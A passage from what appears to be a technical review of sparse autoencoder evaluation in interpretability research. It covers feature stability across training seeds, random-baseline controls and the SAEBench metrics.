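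A feature that copies an earlier word may help produce "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, because the tokens it promotes depend on the word the model has to copy. The label "copies an earlier word" could be correct even though no list of promoted tokens would describe the feature. Hoang and colleagues suggest that ablating a feature labelled "France" might favour other countries in one prompt and another language in the next, but they did not test this explanation.

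This makes it harder to summarise a feature's effect in a few words, as the output labels described earlier do. It also makes a steering demonstration on one or two prompts weak evidence. It would be more reliable to repeat the intervention on many prompts that the researcher did not use to choose the feature, and to report how often the output changes as the label predicts, changes in some other way or stays the same.

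The figures come from one layer of one model, and the cutoffs for calling an effect consistent are partly a matter of choice. More features might count as consistent with different cutoffs. Detecting a concept would still differ from having a predictable effect, because how later layers respond to even a fixed change in the activation depends on the rest of the prompt.

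## Whether retraining finds the same features

The tests so far take one trained dictionary as given. To test stability, researchers retrain the SAE from different random starting weights, which are set by a number called the seed.

### Pairing the features of two dictionaries

Two dictionaries can't be compared entry by entry, because the order of the entries is arbitrary. Feature 2117 in one run may be feature 40 in the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, therefore paired the features first:

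1. Train two SAEs on the same activations, in the same order, from different seeds.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every feature direction in the first dictionary and every one in the second.
3. Give each feature exactly one partner, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently.
4. Count the pairs whose similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7.

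Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, average the similarities instead of counting pairs. For two dictionaries of m features with directions aᵢ and bⱼ of length 1, their mean correlation coefficient is

MCC = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ · b_π(i)|

where π is the pairing that makes the sum largest. Suppose the first run finds a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a₃ = (0, 0, 1), and the second finds b₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), b₂ = (0, 1, 0) and b₃ = (0, 0.8, 0.6). The similarities are:

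| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

The most similar pair is a₂ and b₁, but matching them would leave a₁ with nothing similar. Pairing a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₂ and a₃ with b₃ gives the highest total, for an MCC of (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.73. Two of the three features have a match at a threshold of 0.7, all three do at 0.5, and none does at 0.9.

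Some studies match every feature to its nearest neighbour, even if another feature already has the same match. In this example, that would raise the average to 0.79 and give a₂ a match at 0.9. The difference is small in real dictionaries, where Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm pairs most features with their nearest neighbours anyway.

The choice of which vectors to compare matters more. Paulo and Belrose paired the decoder directions and the encoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. If the encoder directions in the example paired a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, the number of shared features would drop from two to zero. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both this strict count and a looser one based on decoder directions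 alone.

The MCC can also mislead because it uses absolute values. It gives a perfect score to two features that point in opposite directions, even though such features don't fire on the same inputs, as Bal's inert matches showed.

### How many features come back

Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features under the strict rule. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run still appeared in no other run. Overlap was lower for SAEs with more features or higher values of k, and it increased with longer training.

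Features without a counterpart had lower detection scores on average, but some scored high. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87, although the feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated label. A good label therefore doesn't imply that another run would find the feature.

Earlier results suggested that features were more stable across seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite work on GPT-2 in which more than 90% of features were shared. Those dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU. Paulo and Belrose also found in their own comparison that ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs of the same sparsity.

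Song and colleagues found the opposite. On Pythia-160M, TopK and BatchTopK had the highest consistency of the designs they tested, with an MCC of about 0.80 for TopK. MCC is an average similarity across pairs of features, so every pair could have a similarity of 0.80, and the score doesn't mean that 80% of features were shared. They also tuned each design for consistency, and their standard SAE had many features that rarely fired, which lowered its average. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) uses the disagreement as an example of how such comparisons depend on which features researchers count and what they randomise.

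Pairs of runs also can't show whether a particular feature is reliable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated a reappearance probability for each feature:

p = runs with a similar feature / other runs

Two features are similar if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A feature counts as stable if p is at least 0.95 and unstable if p is at most 0.05. In the main setting, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. The table compares designs with 16,384 features on the same layer.

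| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

These results support Paulo and Belrose's finding about ReLU SAEs, but the ReLU SAE also reconstructs the activations worst. Better reconstruction doesn't always mean less stable features, since the JumpReLU SAE explains as much variance as the last TopK SAE and has more stable features. With more training, the share of unstable features in the main TopK setting fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

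Rare features are the least consistent across training runs. In a TopK SAE that Song and colleagues trained, features that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent features. A feature for an uncommon medical finding would therefore be among the most likely to disappear on retraining.

### What stable and unstable features contribute

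Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of either stable or unstable features from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable features because those fire less often. Removing the stable ones still reduced explained variance and worsened the model's next-token predictions much more. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, so unstable features seem to respond more often to fragments of words.

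Stable features therefore carry most of the useful signal on average. The test can't rule out that a particular unstable feature matters, because both measures average over all tokens, and a feature needed on only a few rare tokens would barely affect either measure.

Training 96 SAEs takes a lot of compute, so in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M from three seeds and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. They then used logistic regression to predict stability from six statistics from one run, including how often and how strongly the feature fires and how similar it is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

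The prediction separated stable from unstable features with an AUC of 0.869. The best single predictor was similarity to neighbours, at 0.816, while firing frequency alone reached 0.610. Features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones, though Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts that every run has to cover.

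The score applies only to clear cases, because the researchers left out features with a match in one of the other runs but not both. The labels are also rough, because they rest on only two comparison runs. A feature that reappears in 75% of runs has a 56% chance of matching in both and counting as stable. But repeating the analysis with five seeds didn't weaken the result.

Stability depended heavily on the training settings. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256. At k = 256, most features never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. At k = 64, the share of clear cases that were stable rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. A predictor fitted at 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 at a billion. On GPT-2, the method scored below chance until its statistics were rescaled. The method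 can help researchers decide which features to check, but a figure for one dictionary doesn't apply to another with different settings.

### When a match has a different effect

Two features can point in nearly the same direction and still fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore ablated a feature and, separately, its match from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the output of two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. If δ is the change from the first ablation and δ′ the change from the second, the error is

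ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning that the two changes differ by no more than half the size of the first.

The share of matched pairs that passed was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions. In the 12% setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with cosine similarity above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder directions failed.

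A similar error computed from what the two features add at the edited layer helps explain these failures. It equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' firing strengths across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose two features fire identically, so that ρ and r are both 1, but their directions have a cosine of 0.7. The error is 2 − 1.4 = 0.6, well above 0.25. With equal strengths, the product cρ must be at least 0.875 to pass. The usual threshold of 0.7 is therefore too lenient for anyone who wants to replace one feature with its match and get the same effect.

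This calculation wrongly predicted the result of the full test for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images, so it can serve as a screen that takes little compute. The pass rates may be unusually low. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, and in the setting with the 12% rate, 552 features fired on each patch. Lim and colleagues' results suggest that little training data and many active features both reduce stability.

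### Why equally good dictionaries differ

Sometimes the data don't determine which directions an SAE should learn, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Suppose part of an activation varies equally in every direction of a three-dimensional space. One dictionary covers this space with six features, pointing both ways along each axis. Another uses the directions (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (2, 2, −1)/3 and their opposites. Each can rebuild this part of every activation exactly with at most three features. No feature in one dictionary has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none match at a threshold of 0.7, although both dictionaries describe the space equally well.

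Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable features arise in this way, though they don't claim that all do. The directions of unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than those of stable ones, and the main dimensions from one seed also described the unstable features of other seeds well. The researchers saw the same pattern with planted features that shared a plane. But the unstable features spread over an effective 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and two subspaces that large would overlap considerably by chance.

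Retraining can also find different features because training settles in different local optima, even when one is better than the others. Paulo and Belrose attribute the lack of universality to this. Low similarity between runs doesn't show which cause is responsible. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, interprets a mean similarity of about 0.35 between seeds as a sign of "different but equally valid decompositions", but poorly trained dictionaries could produce the same figure.

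Under strict conditions, only one dictionary fits the activations, up to the order and scale of its entries. Song and colleagues use a theorem that proves this for a suitable set of examples when activations are exact sums of k directions and no two sets of k feature values give the same activation. For a dictionary of m features, the theorem's set contains k × C(m, k)² examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m. That is 940,800 examples for 16 features and k = 3, and far more than any dataset contains for thousands of features and k = 64. Real reconstructions also aren't exact, so the theorem shows that a unique dictionary is possible but doesn't guarantee that two real SAEs will agree.

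Dictionary size also changes which features an SAE finds, and feature splitting suggests that no single size gives the right units. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that SAEs of different sizes draw on one underlying list of features. In their theory, a small SAE with suitable sparsity recovers the most common features, and larger SAEs keep those and add rarer ones. A general feature that splits should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and the specific features it split into.

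They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in every larger size up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method. Some general features disappeared at middle sizes and returned at larger ones. This is good evidence for a common core of features, but about 30% of the small dictionaries' features lacked a match in at least one larger size. The result is also harder to reconcile with Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries, unless the sparsity in those SAEs was unsuitable.

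### Archetypal SAEs and shared starting points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make vision dictionaries more stable by restricting where their directions can lie. They grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters and required each dictionary entry to be a weighted average of the cluster centres. A relaxed version allows a small correction:

D = WC + Λ

Here each row of D is one dictionary entry, C contains the cluster centres, each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to 1, and Λ is the correction, whose size has a fixed limit.

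On DINOv2, the relaxed version had an average matched similarity of 0.93 across runs, compared with 0.54 for a TopK SAE. It reconstructed the activations almost equally well, explaining 89.3% of the variance compared with 89.5%. However, the dictionary's coherence, a measure of how similar its closest entries are, rose from 0.73 to 0.97, and nearly identical directions are hard to label as separate concepts.

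Brzozowski and Chung dispute that the restriction causes the stability. The clustering always gives the same centres, and W initially selects them in the same order, so every run begins with an identical dictionary. When they gave the archetypal SAEs random starting points on Pythia-160M, the average distance to the nearest feature in the other run (1 minus cosine similarity) ended at about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

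They also found that the similarity measure can inflate agreement. If all activations share a large average component, the cluster centres point in roughly the same direction even when they otherwise differ. For DINOv2, the average similarity between centres was 0.30 before they subtracted the mean activation and about 0 afterwards.

The comparison with random starts comes from a language model, so it doesn't show how much the restriction helps in vision, but it does show that the original experiment couldn't separate the effect of the restriction from that of the shared start. Fixing the starting point may still be useful for keeping the same labels after retraining, but the agreement is then not evidence that the features belong to the model. The same caution applies to Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all started from the same seed, according to Paulo and Belrose.

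Another remedy is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE that started from them. The new SAE had more stable features and nearly the same explained variance, but the method requires training the other SAEs first.

### Small changes to the input

A small change to the input can also stop a feature from firing, without any retraining, as the paraphrase tests by Huang and colleagues showed. Suppose a TopK SAE with k = 1 has features in the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). For the activation (0.94, 0.32), the encoder computes 0.940 for the first feature and 0.944 for the second, so the second fires. If the activation changes by about 1.4%, to (0.95, 0.31), the values become 0.950 and 0.946, and the first feature fires instead, which replaces the whole explanation.

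Sparse codes had shown a related weakness before SAEs became popular. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) found that they were robust to noise but could change considerably under distortions that didn't change the object in the image. For language models, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes measuring how much small token edits change the correspondence between concepts and features. It assumes that such edits usually change the meaning only slightly, which needs checking for each edit. Adding "no" before "pleural effusion", for example, reverses the meaning, and a good feature may correctly respond to that change.

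### One correct list, or several useful ones

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses. Song and colleagues reply that better designs and longer training can make dictionaries much more consistent, and that claims about causes or safety depend on this consistency. Peng and colleagues go further and treat the features that differ between dictionaries as different parts of one list.

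A feature that does not reappear after retraining may still be accurate. In one synthetic test, where the dictionary had twice as many entries as there were true features, Song and colleagues found that the SAEs matched the true features well (0.95) but matched each other less well (0.77). Because of the extra entries, different runs had learned different good approximations. Researchers can also measure an unstable feature's error rates and ablate it, and the results remain valid for the dictionary that contains the feature.

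Instability is a bigger problem for claims about what a model lacks. If a third of the features in a typical run appear in no other run, failing to find an effusion feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent effusions. Instability also makes the number of features an unreliable measure of how many concepts a model has.

Stability doesn't prove that a feature is real, either. Runs may agree because they share a starting point, or because they see the data in the same order, as in the studies by Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues. They could also agree because of patterns in the text that have little to do with what the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues checked this by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the resulting features still received high detection scores, but few were stable, so the text alone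 doesn't explain the stability they found in the trained model.

Absorption is harder to rule out by retraining, because the pressure for sparsity favours it in every run. A feature for female names could reappear each time but always fail to activate on "Lily", and its reappearance would make it look reliable.

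## Comparing features with random baselines

To use a random baseline, a researcher removes the learning that a test should detect, runs the test again and compares the scores. If they barely differ, a high score is weak evidence of learning. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, used a random baseline when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights.

Interpretability researchers know this kind of check mainly from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. Some methods produced nearly the same map after the researchers randomised the classifier's upper layers. Such maps look convincing because they follow the outlines of objects, which are in the image regardless of whether the classifier has learned anything.

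For an SAE, a researcher can randomise the pairing of labels with features, the dictionary, or the model itself. Besides the random labels mentioned earlier, Paulo and colleagues scored labels for an SAE that nobody had trained. The median scores were:

| | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Untrained SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Trained SAE, random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |

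Intervention scores also separated the trained SAE from both controls, but these controls are easy to beat. Random labels show what score a judge gives when the label is useless, and an untrained SAE has not been fitted to the activations at all. Harder controls keep more of the real system.

### Chance matches in large dictionaries

Searching a large dictionary for a concept produces good matches even if no feature has anything to do with it. Suppose a researcher computes the correlation between "striped belly" and each of m features on n photographs. For an unrelated feature, the correlation in the sample varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of m such correlations is roughly

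r_max ≈ √(2 ln m / n)

With 65,536 features and 200 photographs, the formula gives √(22.2 / 200) = 0.33, slightly above the typical best match of about 0.30. With 2,000 photographs, it gives 0.11. Shrinking the dictionary to 1,000 features while keeping 200 photographs would only lower the value from 0.33 to 0.26, so a larger test set helps much more than a smaller dictionary.

The calculation assumes that the features are independent of one another and of the concept, and that the photographs are independent of one another. Many SAE features overlap, which makes a chance match less likely than calculated. Including several photographs of the same bird makes a chance match more likely.

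The formula does not work for features that rarely fire. Suppose 4 of the 200 photographs show the concept and every feature fires on exactly two photographs, chosen at random. The probability that both show the concept is 6 in 19,900, so by chance about 20 of the 65,536 features would fire only on photographs that show the concept. Each would have a PPV of 100% and a correlation of 0.70 with the concept.

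As with error rates, the remedy is to score the chosen feature on fresh examples. If the original match was luck, the correlation on 200 fresh examples will average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

One of many random directions can also align with a concept by chance, and testing on new data doesn't rule this out. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the one closest to a concept's direction has a cosine similarity of roughly √(2 ln m / d), which is 0.10 for 73,728 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. This overlap is small, but a feature with that direction would still respond to the concept on new examples. The overlap can be larger in real activations because they vary much more along some directions than others.

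Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that dictionary size alone can inflate scores in sparse probing, where a researcher picks the feature that best separates examples with and without a concept and trains a classifier on it. They scored the classifier on held-out examples, so chance patterns in the training sample can't explain a high score. However, a large dictionary can still contain a direction that happens to separate the concept, and measuring this effect requires a random dictionary.

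### SAEs trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, kept the SAE's training intact and randomised the model. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each:

- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
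- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word gets a different vector every time.

Heap and colleagues labelled 100 features per SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained model and the three random ones overlapped across layers, while the version with fresh noise scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. This agrees with earlier work on a one-layer model, which they cite as having found a clear difference.

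The contrast with the noise version suggests that features from a random network can be labeled because the network still gives each token a consistent vector, and the later layers pass much of that information along. An SAE can then find a feature that fires on "stop", and a language model can label it correctly. Fresh noise destroys the link between a word and its vector, leaving nothing to label. Heap and colleagues also tested small random networks on artificial data. They found some evidence that these networks preserve the sparse structure of their inputs and some that they add to it, but did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

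The features did differ in a way that the scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's firing spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ qₜ log₂ qₜ

where qₜ is the share of the feature's total firing that falls on token t. A feature that fires only on "stop" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens even in late layers. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, since a feature that fires on eight unrelated words also has an entropy of 3. But it shows that two sets of features can have similar interpretability scores and be quite different in kind.

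Karvonen and colleagues used SAEBench to run a similar check on Pythia-1B, comparing SAEs trained on the finished model with SAEs trained on the same model before training. Interpretability scores, measured by detection, were only slightly higher for the finished model. Most of the measures that use annotated concepts separated the two clearly, including sparse probing and a test of whether ablating a few features removes an unwanted cue from a classifier, such as a person's gender from a classifier of professions.

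Part of that difference comes from the models, not the dictionaries. A probe on the full activations reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so the random model's SAEs had less information to recover. The 84% is also a reason for caution, because it means many concepts can be easy to read from an untrained network, presumably because the words alone reveal them.

On one annotated measure, however, the random model's SAEs scored higher than the trained model's. This measure tests whether ablating the features for one class damages only that class's probe. Karvonen and colleagues advise against reading much into the result, since the score is a change in accuracy and the random model's probes were less accurate to begin with. The same problem affects any measure that depends on the model's ability. Loss recovered, for instance, means little for a model whose predictions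 are poor with or without the SAE.

### Good reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead. They first tested whether good reconstruction implies that an SAE has found the right features, using artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. Every SAE had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, to match the data. They counted a true feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

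| | Equally common features | | Features of varying frequency | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Explained variance | Recovered | Explained variance | Recovered |
| TopK | high | 99.9% | about 0.71 | 43% |
| BatchTopK | about 0.67 | 3 of 3,200 | about 0.71 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.67 | almost none | about 0.71 | 7–9% |

The result for equally common features is more striking, because three designs explained two thirds of the variance with almost entirely wrong directions. When frequencies varied, the SAEs recovered mainly the most common features. A low number of recovered features is then weaker evidence against the SAEs, because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used. An SAE that finds only those features has still found much of what it needs to reconstruct, though it would miss nearly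 every rare concept.

The features in this test were independent, whereas those in real networks are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial features are also correlated, and TopK again came closest to the true features. They found no such advantage for TopK on a real language model.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Because nobody can count recovered features on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which one part kept its random starting values. If a test measures what an SAE has learned, these SAEs should do much worse on it than ordinary ones.

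- In a frozen decoder, every feature's direction stays random, and training adjusts only when the features fire.
- In a frozen encoder, the patterns to which the features respond stay random, and training adjusts the firing thresholds and the directions.
- In a soft-frozen decoder, directions may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing uses the single best feature for each concept, and RAVEL is the fact-swapping test described earlier.

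| | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The fourth measure was the automated interpretability score, based on detection with random silent passages. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

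According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability, probing and causal editing, but no single baseline matches them on all three. The abstract's probing figure of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, and its editing figure of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder.

Guessing scores 0.5 in probing, and a useless method scores about 0.5 in RAVEL. Measured from these scores, the frozen decoder keeps 87% of the trained SAE's advantage in probing, but only a quarter of it in RAVEL. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, the baselines came close to fully trained SAEs in RAVEL because the trained SAEs themselves scored only 0.51 to 0.53.

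Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the trained SAEs outperformed the frozen ones by more than chance. The trained SAEs did so in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in RAVEL. With three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons are inconclusive and don't show that the two perform equally.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The baseline that comes closest to a trained SAE is also the least random. Its features must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, which lets them turn by up to 37 degrees during training. A feature that starts at right angles to a concept's direction can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Without training, the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.10.

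Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any starting direction having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given concept's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. A soft-frozen SAE therefore almost certainly cannot represent an arbitrary concept exactly, but it could still learn a partial match, which may be enough for these tests.

The frozen-decoder baseline also has a trained encoder. Interpretability scores and probing depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, so training can still affect most of what they measure. The frozen-encoder baseline is the more relevant control for both. It had the lowest probing accuracy of the three baselines and far fewer features with good labels.

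To see how much the freedom to turn matters, Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

Each direction in the soft-frozen SAE must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its random starting point. A direction that starts at right angles to a concept can therefore reach a cosine of only 0.31 with it, yet the RAVEL score is still 0.681. The score was 0.562 when the random directions were completely fixed, so a little movement accounts for much of the score. This supports the complaint about RAVEL, because a good score evidently doesn't require directions that closely match any concept. RAVEL's trained mask can also combine many poor directions into a useful group. But the experiment gives no reason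 to think a soft-frozen SAE has learned nothing.

The baseline that limits how far directions can move from their random starting points may be closer to an SAE early in training. After 5% of its training, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 partly for this reason. They suggest that the encoder mainly learns to select useful combinations from a nearly random dictionary, but say they haven't confirmed this.

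### Which control to use

The controls below run roughly from the least to the most demanding, according to how much of the real system each one preserves.

| Control | What it preserves | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | model and dictionary | labels help to predict their own features |
| Untrained SAE | model | training the dictionary helped |
| SAE trained on a random model | text, architecture and SAE training | training the model helped |
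| Frozen encoder or decoder | model and part of the SAE's training | learning the frozen part helped |
| Soft-frozen decoder | model and most of the SAE's training | larger changes of direction helped |

The random model is very hard to beat on interpretability scores in large models, but much easier to beat on annotated concepts. It also tests something different from the frozen SAEs, so a claim that a dictionary reveals what a model has learned needs a comparison with both. Random labels only require another round of scoring, while a frozen SAE requires a full training run, which took about 12 hours on one GPU in the experiments on Gemma and Llama.

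If a trained SAE fails to beat a control, the test has not shown that the learning the control lacks made a difference. The features may still be meaningful, but a good label does not show that the model learned them, since a feature that fires on "stop" in a random network can also have an accurate label. Heap and colleagues say that their result does not imply that SAEs on trained models find nothing of interest. Korznikov and colleagues, in the revised version of their paper, present their result as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend reporting the gap on each measure separately, over several seeds where possible, instead of declaring that an SAE has passed or failed.

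Beating a control on average doesn't validate any particular feature. To defend one label, a researcher can compare its score with the distribution of scores in the control. If 30% of the features in a frozen-encoder control score above 0.7, a score of 0.7 is unremarkable for any single feature, even in a dictionary whose average is far higher than the control's.

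## Building a benchmark when the true features are unknown

Ranking dictionaries that have all learned something is harder than comparing one with a random baseline. It requires checking that the better dictionary scores higher, without having a list of the model's true features.

SAEBench is the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models. Karvonen and colleagues built it from eight metrics and advise against combining them into a single score, since any weighting would be arbitrary:

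- Loss recovered: how well the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction.
- Automated interpretability: how well a language model predicts from a label which passages make a feature fire.
- Sparse probing: how well a few features identify an annotated concept.
- Feature absorption: how much of a first-letter concept sits outside its main features.
- RAVEL: whether swapping feature values changes one fact about an entity and leaves the others alone.
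- Unlearning: whether suppressing features removes knowledge of dangerous biology but not of other subjects.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): whether ablating a few features stops a classifier from relying on an unwanted cue.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): whether ablating the features for one class damages only that class's probe.

They tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, each with about 4,000 to 65,000 features, on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. After a one-time setup, testing one SAE takes just under two hours on a consumer graphics card.

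### Probing, removing a cue, and damaging one probe

Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying the language of a text or the profession in a biography. Each task has four steps:

1. Encode 4,000 training texts with the SAE and average each feature's values over the tokens of a text.
2. Pick the k features whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept.
3. Train a logistic regression on those k features.
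4. Measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

The main results use k = 1. Every SAE clearly beat the same procedure applied to raw activation values, but the SAEs differed little from each other. The raw-activation baseline scored 0.65 on Gemma. The regression also fits its own cutoff, so a feature's score drops little if it often fires weakly on the wrong texts.

SCR starts with a classifier that someone has deliberately misled. In one version, the training biographies include only male professors and female nurses, so a linear classifier can learn to use gender as well as profession. The researchers train another probe to recognise gender, find the n features that contribute most to it, and ablate them. They then test the misled classifier on biographies in which both professions include men and women:

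SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

Here A_base is the classifier's accuracy before ablation, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the desired concept. If ablation raises accuracy from 0.65 to 0.80 and the probe reaches 0.95, the score is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. Features that mix gender with profession score lower, because ablating them also removes information that the classifier needs.

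TPP needs no misleading data. The researchers train a probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker, and select the n features that matter most to each. With Aⱼ as the accuracy of probe j, and Aᵢⱼ as its accuracy after ablation of the features for class i,

TPP = average of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) for i = j, minus average of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) for i ≠ j

The published formula has the signs reversed. If ablating a class's own features lowers its probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 2 points, the score is 0.18. Both SCR and TPP keep the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Karvonen and colleagues varied n from 5 to 500 and used 20 for their main results.

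### Worse reconstruction, better separation

Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered when L0 was below 100, but first on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200. Most papers on new designs had compared only reconstruction at a given sparsity, and a researcher who did the same here would have rejected the design that separated concepts best.

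The gap also grew with dictionary size. Between 4,000 and 65,000 features, SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. Most other designs also got worse when Karvonen and colleagues ablated more than 20 features, which suggests that the fall doesn't come only from ablating a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suspect that feature splitting is the cause, and the nested Matryoshka dictionaries may limit it.

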